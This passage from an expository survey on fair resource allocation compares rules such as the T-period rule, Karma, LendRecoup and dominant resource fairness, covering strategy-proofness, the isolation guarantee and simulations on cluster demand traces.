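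An agent with rare bursts gains only if the others can spare their units when it needs them. *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2021) gives an example, shown here with ten agents and ten rounds. Each agent has an endowment of one unit per round. Agent 1 wants ten units in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the others want two in every round. Max-min fairness in each round, flexible lending and the T-period rule described below all give agent 1 a single useful unit. If the whole pool had gone to agent 1 in the first round and been split equally among the others afterwards, every agent would have received ten useful units in total.

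A rule can arrange this only if everyone's demands are known in advance. Li and colleagues study that case and apply max-min fairness to each agent's total over all the rounds. They prove that no agent or group of agents can gain by lying, but the rule guarantees only half of the fixed-partition payoff. No rule that maximises the smallest total, relative to endowments, can guarantee more.

Suppose one of ten agents needs one unit in each of ten rounds, while the other nine need nothing in the first five rounds and want as many units as they can get in the last five. The fixed partition gives the steady agent ten useful units and the others five each. Equalising the totals gives everyone 5.5. The steady agent loses almost half its payoff because the units it used in the first five rounds count towards its total, although nobody else wanted them.

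### The T-period rule

For agents that insist on the full guarantee, Freeman and colleagues offer the T-period rule. It divides time into blocks of 2*T* rounds. In the first *T* rounds of a block, agents can borrow units that others do not want. In the last *T* rounds they pay them back, and reports have no effect. An agent that received $y_i$ units in the first half gets

$$\frac{2T e_i - y_i}{T}$$

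units in each round of the second half. An agent can give up at most its whole endowment during repayment, so it can borrow no more than $T e_i$ units in a block.

With *T* = 1, agent 1 in the four-round example can have only two of the three units it wants in round 1. It must repay the extra one in round 2, when it needs a unit itself. With *T* = 2, it gets three units and then one, and repays in rounds 3 and 4. The useful units each agent receives under the different rules are:

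| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partition | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| T-period rule, *T* = 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| T-period rule, *T* = 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Flexible lending | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Max-min fairness in each round, honest reports | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 11 |

The rule is strategy-proof when *T* is 1 or 2. An agent that always reports exactly its endowment receives that amount in every round, and it does at least as well by reporting honestly, so the isolation guarantee holds.

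At *T* = 3, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose five agents each have an endowment of 1. Agent 1 wants 3, 3 and 0 units in the three borrowing rounds, agent 2 wants 0, 3 and 3, and both want one unit in each repayment round. The other three agents want nothing. If agent 1 is honest, it gets 5.25 useful units. If it asks for only 2 units in round 1, it loses one useful unit then but keeps more of its borrowing limit for round 2, where it gains half a unit at agent 2's expense. Agent 2 can then borrow more in round 3 and takes some of the surplus that agent 1 would otherwise have to accept. Agent 1 therefore has less to repay and gains 0.625 units in the repayment rounds, which brings its total to 5.375.

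Reporting one's endowment is still safe at any *T*, so agents keep a fixed-strategy guarantee even where the rule is not strategy-proof and honest reporting may not be their best strategy.

On the Google data, the versions with *T* = 1 and *T* = 2 did better than the fixed partition but had lower totals than the other sharing rules. A version with one long borrowing period and one long repayment period reached 87 per cent of the total under max-min fairness, but it is not strategy-proof.

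*Sharing is Caring* (Hossain, 2019) proposes a different compromise, in which each agent first gets what its own share would provide, and agents that have contributed more in the past have priority for the rest. The rule keeps the isolation guarantee and wastes nothing, and in Hossain's tests it produced higher total welfare than the rules of Freeman and colleagues. However, reporting demand honestly is guaranteed to be best only for agents that care about the current round alone. Others may gain by asking for too little now to earn priority later. Hossain calls this unavoidable, citing the results of Freeman and colleagues, but the conflicts they found arise only when units beyond an agent's demand still have value to it. In Hossain's model such units have no value, so max-min fairness in each round would keep the isolation guarantee, waste nothing and make honesty best even for agents that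 care about later rounds.

### Serving agents one after another

So far, all agents have reported at the same time. But a charity that distributes medical supplies may have to serve one hospital before it learns what the next one needs. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies a planner with a fixed stock who visits agents in turn. The planner announces a rule, the agent reports a demand, and the planner makes an allocation that is final.

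An agent with demand *d* that receives *x* units gets

$$\min(x, d) - c\,\max(x - d, 0).$$

This is the same payoff as in the computing pool, with *H* = 1 and *L* = −*c*, so surplus units now reduce an agent's payoff. Agents may still exaggerate their needs, because a planner who wants to keep stock for later may give them less than they ask for.

Salamat and colleagues describe every deterministic rule under which agents do best by reporting their demand honestly. In each, the planner chooses a set of possible amounts, and each agent gets the amount it would like most if its reported demand were true. An agent can get any amount in the set by making the right report, so it would lie if an honest report got it anything other than its favourite.

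The simplest such rule is a cap, which gives each agent what it asks for up to a limit. The set of amounts can also have gaps. If it includes *v* and *w* but nothing in between, agents with demands in the gap get *v* when their demand is below

$$\frac{v + c\,w}{1 + c},$$

and *w* when it is above.

The planner aims to keep the fill rate, the fraction of an agent's demand that it receives, high for the worst-served agent. Salamat and colleagues prove that, with two agents, a cap is the best truthful rule when *c* is small enough. Any *c* up to 1 is small enough if, among demands that the stock can cover, larger ones are at least as likely as smaller ones.

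A cap may not be best when surplus is costly. In one example with *c* = 10 and a stock of 0.45, the best cap is about 0.169 and achieves a value of 0.35 on the planner's measure. A rule that allows any amount up to 0.071, or else exactly 0.176, achieves 0.37. Under this rule, an agent that needs 0.1, for example, gets only 0.071, which saves stock. The agent will not claim to need more, because an allocation of 0.176 would leave it with a costly surplus.

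Salamat and colleagues also simulated three agents in 1,440 scenarios in which a planner wrongly assumes that reports are honest. Agents then exaggerate just enough to get their true demand, or as close to it as the rule allows, and leave too little for those who come later. The loss in the planner's measure was largest at intermediate levels of stock, averaging 36.4 percentage points when the stock was 40 per cent of expected demand and 34.0 points at 60 per cent. When stock is very scarce, the rule limits even the largest requests, and when it is plentiful, honest agents get nearly all they need anyway.

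The best truthful rule recovered part of the loss. When surplus was cheap, the gain averaged over all stock levels was 12.0 points if demand was fairly predictable and 7.9 points if it varied widely.

The agents in this model are not entitled to a fixed share. A cap can still provide the isolation guarantee if it always equals the remaining stock divided by the number of agents still to be served. No agent then takes more than an equal share of what is left, so the equal share of those who follow never shrinks. If three agents share six units and want 1, 4 and 4 in that order, they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5, compared with 1, 2 and 2 under a fixed partition. If the agent that wants 1 comes last, the others get 2 each and one unit goes unused, which is the same result as under a fixed partition.

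## A computing pool that remembers who lent and who borrowed

Max-min fairness applied separately in each round keeps no record of who lent and who borrowed. If units beyond an agent's demand are worthless to it, as they are throughout this section, the rule is efficient and strategy-proof and provides the isolation guarantee. But an agent can lend for a long time and get nothing back. Zahedi and Freeman give an example with three agents who each own one unit per round. Each agent wants six units in total over three rounds, but agent 3 wants all six of its units in the last round. Each cell gives the agent's demand, followed by its allocation.

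| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 1 |

Agent 3 gets exactly what its own share would have given it, so the isolation guarantee holds. Agents 1 and 2 each get one unit more than their own shares would have given them, both lent by agent 3. When agent 3 needs units itself, the rule treats it as if it had never lent any. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) proves that such gaps between agents can grow in proportion to the number of agents, even if all have the same average demand.

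### Equalising the totals

The obvious fix is to equalise what agents have received over time. Dynamic max-min fairness gives each round's units to the agents that have received least so far, relative to their endowments, and gives no one more than they ask for. In the example, agents 1 and 2 have received three units each when round 3 begins, and agent 3 has received none. Agent 3 therefore gets all three units, and everyone ends with three.

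However, Freeman and colleagues show that this rule breaks the isolation guarantee. Suppose three agents each have an endowment of 3 units per round. In each of the first nine rounds they want 1, 2 and 6 units, and the pool of nine meets every demand. By the tenth round, when they want 9, 9 and 6, they have received totals of 9, 18 and 54. The rule gives all nine units to agent 1, which brings it level with agent 2. Agent 2 therefore finishes with 18 units, when it would have had 21 by keeping its own share.

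Agent 2 never borrowed. It lent one unit in each of the first nine rounds and then could not get even its own three units when it needed them. Those units went to agent 1 because agent 1 had used less, although it had used less only because it had needed less.

The rule also rewards misreporting. Suppose three agents each own one unit. Agent 1 wants three units in every round, agent 2 wants three in rounds 1 and 3, and agent 3 wants three in round 2. Agent 1 does better if it claims to need nothing in round 1:

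| Agent 1's report in round 1 | Received in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

Agent 1 loses 1.5 units in round 1 by lying. But it then enters round 2 level with agent 3 instead of ahead of it, and round 3 well behind agent 2, so it gains 1.875 units in those two rounds. Agent 2's total also rises, from 3.375 units to 3.75. Both gains come from agent 3, whose total falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

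### How Karma works

Karma guarantees each agent a certain amount and keeps a record of past rounds. Each agent has an endowment of *f* units. The operator chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and each agent is guaranteed up to α*f* units in each round if it needs them. The remaining (1 − α)*f* units of each endowment go into a common pool, along with any guaranteed units that their owners do not need.

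An agent that wants more than its guaranteed amount borrows from the pool and spends one credit per unit. Every agent receives (1 − α)*f* credits per round in return for the units it always puts in the pool. It also earns one credit for each guaranteed unit it gives up that another agent borrows.

If requests exceed the pool, each unit goes to the borrower with the most credits at that moment. If the pool has more than enough, Karma first lends the guaranteed units that agents have given up, starting with those of the agent with the fewest credits, who therefore gets the first chance to earn more.

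In an example from Vuppalapati and colleagues, agents A, B and C each have an endowment of 2 and start with six credits. With α = 1/2, each is guaranteed one unit per round.

| Round | Units received by A, B and C | Credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 8, 8, 8 | |

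In the first three rounds, the agents get everything they ask for. In the last two, they want more than the six units available, and C gets most of the pool because it has the most credits. Max-min fairness in each round would have given the agents totals of 10, 9 and 5.

Karma uses credits only to rank agents, not as a budget. An agent without credits could not borrow even idle units, which would waste them, so Karma gives everyone enough credits at the start that nobody runs out. Under flexible lending, by contrast, an agent that has spent its tokens gets nothing more. A newcomer to Karma starts with the average balance of the existing agents.

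When α is 0, an agent gets *f* credits in each round and spends one for every unit it receives. The agent with the most credits is then always the one that has received the fewest units, so Karma is the same rule as dynamic max-min fairness.

A higher α makes each agent safer but returns less to lenders. An agent's guaranteed units alone give it at least a fraction α of what its own share would, so Karma provides a partial isolation guarantee of α. At α = 1 the guarantee is complete, but borrowers never have to give up any of their own units. In the opening example, agent 3 gets three units if α is 0, two if α is 1/2 and only one if α is 1. In the ten-round example, agent 2 gets 18 + 3α units, which is less than the 21 from its own share unless α is 1.

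### Karma on recorded demands

Remembering who lent and who borrowed matters only if users' demands vary over time. Vuppalapati and colleagues measured this variation in two sets of records. One covers more than 2,000 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company, over 14 days in February and March 2018. The other covers eight Google clusters, each with 1,000 to 2,000 users, over 30 days. The Google records appear to be the May 2019 trace that Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Borg*.

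For 40 to 70 per cent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the mean. For comparison, a demand equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice its mean has a standard deviation of 0.58 times the mean. For as many as 20 per cent of users, the standard deviation was about equal to the mean or larger, and for a few it was 12 to 43 times the mean. Demand could also change quickly. One Snowflake customer's need for processors changed as much as sixfold within tens of seconds, and 87 per cent of a sample of 100 customers showed similar patterns.

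To test Karma, Vuppalapati and colleagues built a shared memory cache on Amazon's cloud. They picked 100 Snowflake customers and a 15-minute window at random, and divided the window into 900 rounds of one second. Each customer had an endowment of ten slices of memory, and α was 1/2. The records show how much memory each customer needed but not how the customer used it, so the experimenters generated random reads and writes within that amount. Data that did not fit in a customer's slices came from remote storage, which was 50 to 100 times slower.

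The fastest customer completed 7.8 times as many operations per second as the slowest under the fixed partition, 4.3 times as many under max-min fairness in each round, and 1.8 times as many under Karma. The researchers' main measure of disparity, the median customer's speed divided by the slowest customer's, was about 2.4 times lower under Karma than under max-min fairness. The gap in average delay shrank by the same factor, but the gap in the delay of the slowest 0.1 per cent of requests shrank by a factor of only 1.2.

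This greater equality did not reduce the pooling gain. Both sharing rules used about 95 per cent of the memory and completed about 1.4 times as many operations as the fixed partition. Changing α did not affect these totals. Lower values made allocations more equal, but even at α = 1 they were more equal than under max-min fairness applied in each round, because Karma still lends spare units to the users with the most credits.

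Vuppalapati and colleagues also tested customers who hoard, asking for their full endowment even when they need less, and for more when they need more. Customers who stopped hoarding met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand, on average. With α = 1/2, only half the endowment is free, so a hoarder spends credits on units it leaves idle and then has a weaker claim when it needs to borrow.

However, the hoarders stayed in the pool and kept borrowing, so this test does not show how customers would have done with a private share. An average gain could also hide losses for some customers.

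### What credit fairness requires

Zahedi and Freeman set out to define what is unfair about a rule that never repays lenders. They call a rule credit fair if some system of credit balances, all starting at zero, satisfies five conditions in every round:

1. An agent that uses less than its endowment loses no credits and gains at most the difference. An agent that uses more gains no credits and loses at most the difference.
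2. If all agents but one together use more units than they own, the remaining agent gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. An agent that is not in debt gets its endowment if it asks for that much. An agent in debt can count on its endowment minus what it owes.
5. No agent gets more than its endowment plus its balance while another agent with unmet demand gets less than *its* endowment plus balance.

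Nobody lends anything under the fixed partition, so every balance is zero and all five conditions are met. Credit fairness requires repayment only if there is lending, and the requirement to lend comes from Pareto efficiency.

Any rule that is both credit fair and Pareto efficient also provides the isolation guarantee. To see why, let *U* be the number of useful units an agent has received so far, *c* its balance, and *V* what its own share would have given it. After every round,

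$$U + c \;\ge\; V .$$

If the pool can meet all demands in a round, efficiency requires it to do so. An agent that wants no more than its endowment gets as much as its own share would have provided, and loses no credits. An agent that wants more gets it and loses at most one credit for each extra unit.

If demand exceeds the pool, every unit is in use. Conditions 1 and 2 then give lenders exactly one credit for each unit they lend. The total cannot grow, so borrowers must lose exactly one credit for each unit they borrow. The balance of an agent with endowment *e* that receives *a* units therefore changes by *e* − *a*. Its units and credits together rise by *e*, at least what its own share would have been worth in that round.

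This inequality is not enough on its own, because credits are worthless to an agent that never gets to spend them. But by condition 4, an agent can get less in a round than its own share would have provided only if it started that round in debt. It never has to repay more than it owes, so its balance is zero or negative afterwards.

Suppose *U* fell below *V* for the first time in some round. The agent would have fallen short in that round, so *c* would be at most zero. The inequality would then make *U* at least *V*, a contradiction. An agent may get less in a round than its own share would have provided, but only to repay units it has already used.

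### Why strategy-proofness has to go

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. A rule is anonymous if it ignores who the agents are, so that swapping two agents' reports simply swaps their allocations. The proof uses three agents with endowments of 1. If they report honestly, the other properties force these allocations:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
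|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 2 |
| Agent 2 | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |

Agent 2 borrows agent 3's unit in round 1 and repays it in round 2, so it has no debt in round 5 and can claim its own unit. That leaves two units for agent 1, which gets four in total.

Suppose instead that agent 1 claims to need nothing in round 1. Agent 2 then takes all three units and owes two. In round 2, agents 1 and 3 have identical records and demands, so an anonymous rule must give them 1.5 units each. Agent 2 still owes a unit when round 5 begins, which cancels its claim to its own unit, and agent 1 gets all three, for a total of 4.5. Agent 1 gains by letting agent 2 run up a debt that falls due when agent 1 most needs the units.

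Zahedi and Freeman do not know whether a rule that treats agents differently could avoid this. A rule can have any two of the three properties. Max-min fairness in each round is efficient and strategy-proof, the fixed partition is credit fair and strategy-proof, and a rule called LendRecoup is credit fair and efficient.

### LendRecoup

LendRecoup keeps a balance for each agent, which rises by one for each unit the agent lends and falls by one for each unit it borrows. If the pool can meet all demands, the rule meets them and assigns any leftover units to agents with low demand. These agents have no use for the extra units, but assigning them ensures that lenders gain only as many credits as borrowers lose.

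In a shortage, LendRecoup first limits each agent's request to its endowment plus its balance, or to zero if it owes more than its endowment. If the limited requests add up to at least the whole pool, the rule divides the pool among them by max-min fairness, without using past totals. If they add up to less, every agent gets its limited request, and the rule gives the remaining units to whichever agents with unmet demand have received the least so far relative to their endowments.

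In the opening example, agents 1 and 2 each borrow half a unit in each of rounds 1 and 2. By round 3 they each owe one unit, and agent 3 has two credits. So in round 3 agents 1 and 2 can claim nothing, and agent 3 can claim three units. All three agents end with a total of three units.

In the ten-round example, agents 1 and 2 enter the last round with 18 and 9 credits, while agent 3 owes 27. Agents 1 and 2 each have enough credits to claim the nine units they want. The rule splits the pool equally between them, although agent 1 has received less so far and has more credits. Agent 2 finishes with 22.5 units, which is more than its own share would have given it. The totals for agents 1, 2 and 3 under each rule are:

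| Rule | Opening example | Ten-round example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partition | 3, 3, 1 | 12, 21, 30 |
| Max-min fairness in each round | 4, 4, 1 | 12, 21, 57 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness (Karma, α = 0) | 3, 3, 3 | 18, 18, 54 |
| Karma, α = 1/2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 15, 19.5, 55.5 |
| Karma, α = 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 12, 21, 57 |
| LendRecoup | 3, 3, 3 | 13.5, 22.5, 54 |

LendRecoup is *online* strategy-proof, which means an agent cannot get more useful units in the current round by lying in that round. Honest reporting is therefore best for an agent that ignores the future. LendRecoup is not strategy-proof, however, because an agent that thinks ahead may gain by under-reporting, as in the five-round example.

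Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in 50 simulations, each with 50 agents and 500 rounds of 15 minutes. They took the demands from the 2011 Google trace that Freeman and colleagues had used, and again set each agent's endowment equal to its average demand. The simulations assume honest reports. The averages were:

| Rule | Agents that did worse than with their own share | Worst-off agent's units ÷ units from its own share | Lowest ÷ highest total, relative to endowment |
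|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness in each round | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Karma, α = 1/2 | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

All four rules are efficient and use the same number of units, so they differ only in who gets them. Under Karma, more than a third of agents did worse than they would have alone, but even the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent. LendRecoup prevented these losses. Its totals were less equal than Karma's, but still much more equal than those under max-min fairness in each round.

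The ranking depends on the measure of equality. Zahedi and Freeman also divided each agent's units by the number its own share would have given it, and compared the lowest of these ratios with the median. By that measure LendRecoup scored 0.87 and the other rules scored 0.83 to 0.85. These differences are small, given that the scores varied by about 0.1 between simulations.

### Two accounts of Karma

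Vuppalapati and colleagues say that Karma guarantees Pareto efficiency, online strategy-proofness and "optimal fairness". Zahedi and Freeman agree that it is efficient, but they classify it as neither strategy-proof nor credit fair, and find that it violates the isolation guarantee unless α is 1. These claims are compatible because the two teams define fairness and strategy-proofness differently.

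Vuppalapati and colleagues consider an allocation fair if everyone receives the same total over time. They prove that in each round Karma makes the smallest total as large as possible, given what agents have already received. In the ten-round example, giving all nine units to agent 1 maximises the smallest total but leaves agent 2 worse off than it would have been alone.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove more than online strategy-proofness. They show that asking for too much never increases an agent's total useful units, because the agent uses up credits on units it does not need. They also acknowledge that asking for too little can increase that total, but by no more than half and only if the agent knows everyone's future demands. Karma therefore does not meet Zahedi and Freeman's requirement that lying never help an agent.

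The proofs in *Karma* also cover only α = 0, while the main experiments use α = 1/2. Vuppalapati and colleagues say that extending the results to higher values is an open problem, and Zahedi and Freeman leave open whether Karma is online strategy-proof for those values. At α = 0, Karma is the rule for which Freeman and colleagues published the ten-round counterexample in 2018. That counterexample assumes that surplus units are worthless, as *Karma* does, although Vuppalapati and colleagues describe the earlier work as dealing with a different setting, in which surplus units have value.

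The experimental results are also consistent with each other. Vuppalapati and colleagues mostly compared users with one another and found that Karma made them more equal. Zahedi and Freeman found the same when they compared totals relative to endowments. They found the losses because they also compared each agent with its own private share.

### Demands declared in advance

Credits can help only agents that lend before they borrow. In the last section's example, one of ten agents wants ten units in the first round and nothing afterwards. Karma and LendRecoup give that agent only one unit, as rules without memory do, because it has no credits when it needs them.

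Li and colleagues' rule applies max-min fairness to totals over all rounds, using demands declared in advance. It would give that agent all ten units, but it guarantees only half of the fixed-partition payoff.

The proof of that guarantee considers two kinds of round separately. For any agent *i*, the poorer group consists of *i* and every other agent whose total, relative to its endowment, is no higher than *i*'s. In the first kind of round, everyone in the poorer group gets all they ask for, so *i* does at least as well as it would with its own share.

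In each remaining round, someone in the poorer group wants more. The poorer group must then be using the whole pool, since the rule would otherwise have moved units to it from richer agents. Let *S* be the total number of units in the pool over these rounds, $e_i$ agent *i*'s endowment and *E* the sum of all endowments. Agent *i*'s own share would have given it at most $e_i S/E$ units in these rounds. The poorer group has received at least *S* units, and nobody in it has more than *i* relative to their endowment, so *i*'s total $u_i$ is at least $e_i S/E$.

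Agent *i*'s total is therefore at least as large as what its own share would have yielded in either kind of round. Adding the two gives

$$V_i \;\le\; u_i + u_i = 2u_i .$$

The steady agent in the last section, which got 5.5 units instead of ten, came close to this bound. With *n* agents, it would get (1 + 1/*n*)/2 of what its own share would provide, which approaches one half as *n* grows. LendRecoup would give the steady agent everything it needs, without advance knowledge, because that agent never goes into debt.

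One could instead consider only the allocations that satisfy the isolation guarantee, and among those make the smallest total as large as possible. Li and colleagues prove that no such rule is strategy-proof, even when agents declare all their demands in advance. In their example, three agents with equal endowments share 6 units in each of two rounds. Agent 1 wants 3 units and then 1, while agents 2 and 3 each want nothing and then 3. Agent 1's own share of 2 units per round would give it 2 useful units and then 1, so the rule must give it at least 3 in total. Agent 1 gets all 3 in the first round, and agents 2 and 3 each get 3 units in the second.

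If agent 1 claims to want 2 units in the second round, its own share would appear to be worth 4 units. The rule then has to give it a unit in the second round as well, which it can use. Agent 1's total rises from 3 to 4, leaving the other 5 units for agents 2 and 3.

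## Processors and memory allocated together

In the computing pools described so far, all units were interchangeable. Real computing tasks need both processors and memory, in varying proportions. In their slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a cluster of 2,000 machines at Facebook in October 2010. Most tasks needed about 2 processors and 2 GB of memory, but some needed mainly processors and others mainly memory.

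One way around the problem is to divide the machines into identical slots, each with a fixed amount of every resource, and allocate the slots. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, note that two widely used systems, Hadoop and Dryad, worked this way. But a task that needs less memory than its slot holds leaves the rest idle, and one that needs more overloads the machine. Operators still commonly divide clusters of graphics processors into fixed quotas, according to *DeepShare* (2026).

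Another rule is to add up each user's percentages of all the resources and equalise the sums. Suppose two users share 70 processors and 70 GB. Each of the first user's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of the second's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. With equal sums, the first user runs 15 tasks and the second runs 20. The first user then has 30 processors and 30 GB, but half the cluster would have given it 35 of each, enough for 17.5 tasks, so this rule breaks the isolation guarantee.

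### Equalising the largest shares

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in a 2011 paper of the same name. The rule compares users only by the resource that each needs most. Two common cluster managers, Apache Mesos and Hadoop YARN, include it, according to *Tight Worst-Case Completion-Time Bounds for Dominant Resource Fairness* (2026).

The standard example has 9 processors, 18 GB of memory and two users with equal entitlements:

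| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per task | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
| Fraction of all processors per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of all memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | Memory | Processors |
| Tasks under an equal split | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Tasks under dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |

A user's dominant share is the fraction it holds of its dominant resource. If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, their dominant shares are 2*y*/9 and *z*/3, which are equal when *z* = 2*y*/3. The tasks then use *y* + 3*z* = 3*y* processors, so the processors run out at *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. Each user has two thirds of its dominant resource, compared with half under an equal split. Four gigabytes of memory stay idle because neither user can run more tasks without processors.

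For the general case, let $d_{ir}$ be the fraction of resource *r* that user *i*'s task needs, divided by the fraction it needs of its dominant resource. This number is 1 for the dominant resource and at most 1 for the others. If every dominant share is *x*, user *i* holds a fraction $x\,d_{ir}$ of resource *r*. The rule raises *x* until some resource runs out, at

$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}} .$$

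In the example, the sums are 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so *x* is 2/3.

The isolation guarantee holds because the rule always gives each user a dominant share of at least 1/*n*. When every dominant share is 1/*n*, no user holds more than 1/*n* of any resource, so the *n* users together need no more than the cluster has. An equal split would give each user exactly 1/*n* of its dominant resource, so no user could run more tasks under an equal split than under the rule.

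The pooling gain depends on users having different dominant resources. If memory is every user's dominant resource, the sum for memory is *n* and each user gets what an equal split would give it. Parkes and colleagues extend the rule and the guarantee to unequal entitlements, including cases where users contributed different fractions of each resource.

If some users have only a little work, the rule has to let the other users' shares keep rising once those users have enough. Braik, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems*, criticise a version that keeps all dominant shares equal even after some users have enough. In their example, that version meets one tenant's demand in full and 54 per cent of the other's, although half of each resource would have covered 60 per cent. If the second tenant's share can keep rising,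 it gets 79 per cent of its demand.

### Why misreporting fails

Suppose a user lies about its needs and the common dominant share changes from *x* to *x′*. If *x′* is no larger than *x*, the user holds no more of its true dominant resource than before, so it cannot run more tasks. If *x′* is larger, all the other users hold more of everything they need, including a resource that ran out under honest reports. Less of that resource is left for the liar, who therefore runs fewer tasks.

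In the example, B gains nothing by claiming to need 2 GB per task, because processors still run out at the same point. If it claims 6 GB, memory runs out first, at a dominant share of one half, and B runs 1.5 tasks instead of 2.

A competitive market is easier to manipulate. If A and B each start with half of everything and trade at market prices, A runs 4.09 tasks and B runs 1.64. This uses all the processors and memory, and both users do better than under an equal split. But if B claims to need 2 GB per task, it gets enough to run 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64.

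Users do manipulate schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues report that one search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time, and that some users ran empty loops to qualify.

In *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, Bonald and Roberts (2014) nevertheless prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the users' task rates and gives the same result as the market in this example. They argue that it performs better when jobs arrive and finish at random, and that strategy-proofness matters little in that setting.

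The argument against lying assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions. A program that can save memory by repeating calculations might run faster with less of one resource and more of another, so having less of the exhausted resource would not prove that it was worse off. In mobile networks, the link between radio capacity and computing power is not proportional either. Braik and colleagues propose a rule that accounts for such links, and report up to 60 per cent less waste than under rules that ignore them.

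A user must also get no value from units beyond what its tasks can use. If those units have even a little value, the conflicts that Freeman and colleagues found for a single resource arise here too, since a single resource is a special case.

The formula for *x* also assumes that everyone needs some of every resource. Suppose one user needs mainly processors and two need mainly memory. If each also needs a trace of the other resource, allocation stops when the memory runs out, leaving half the processors idle. If the first user needs no memory at all, it can keep taking processors until none are left. Parkes and colleagues handle this by running the rule in rounds, dropping users once a resource they need has run out. They prove that no group of users can lie in a way that benefits all its members. One member can still help another without harming itself, by using up a resource that a rival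 needs.

### The cost in total utility

Parkes and colleagues add up the users' dominant shares and show that dominant resource fairness can produce a much lower total than the best allocation. Suppose 100 users share processors and memory. One needs only processors, one needs only memory, and the other 98 need both equally. Giving all the processors to the first and all the memory to the second yields a total of 2. Dominant resource fairness gives each user 1/99 of its dominant resource, for a total of 1.01. With *m* resources, the total can fall to nearly 1/*m* of the best possible.

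Any rule with the isolation guarantee has the same problem, because it must give each of the 98 users 1 per cent of both resources. This leaves 2 per cent of each resource for the two specialists, so the total cannot exceed 0.98 + 0.04 = 1.02.

Parkes and colleagues prove that strategy-proof rules also face this limit in large populations, even if they guarantee nothing else. Suppose all *n* users need both resources equally. At most √*n* of them can hold more than 1/√*n* of both. Any other user would falsely claim to be a specialist if that gave it more than 1/√*n* of both. A strategy-proof rule therefore cannot give that much to most of the users who might make this claim, so every such rule gives little to real specialists in some cases.

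### Tasks that cannot be split

Tasks usually can't be divided, so a user that gets 2.25 tasks' worth of resources can run only two. With indivisible tasks, dominant resource fairness keeps its isolation guarantee and stays strategy-proof, but it is no longer Pareto efficient. Suppose two users share one resource, and each task needs 10 per cent of it for the first user and 40 per cent for the second. Each user gets half, so the first runs five tasks and the second runs one. The second user's unused 10 per cent could have run a sixth task for the first.

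Parkes and colleagues show that no rule for indivisible tasks can be efficient, be strategy-proof and provide the isolation guarantee. Suppose each of two users needs slightly more than half of a resource for one task. An efficient rule must serve one of them, say the first. If the second then falsely claims to need exactly half, the isolation guarantee entitles it to run a task. That leaves too little for the first user, so an efficient rule gives the second everything, which lets it run its real task.

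If strategy-proofness is not required, the other two properties are possible, but the obvious method, which lets the user with the smallest dominant share run the next task, fails. Suppose each of A's tasks needs 25 per cent of a resource and each of B's needs 60 per cent. Whoever goes first, each user runs one task and the remaining 15 per cent is too little for another, although A could have run two tasks on its own half.

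Parkes and colleagues instead compare the shares *after* each possible assignment. Their rule, SequentialMinMax, gives the next task to the user whose assignment would keep the largest dominant share as small as possible. Here A gets two tasks before the rule would take any dominant share above 50 per cent. In general, while any user has fewer tasks than an equal split would support, the rule can give that user a task without taking any dominant share above 1/*n*. It therefore takes nobody above 1/*n* until everyone has the tasks that an equal split would provide.

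### Users who arrive one at a time

*No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2013) considers a cluster whose *n* users arrive one by one and stay. The operator knows *n* but not what later users will need, and cannot take back anything it has given out. After *k* arrivals, it may have given out at most *k*/*n* of each resource in total.

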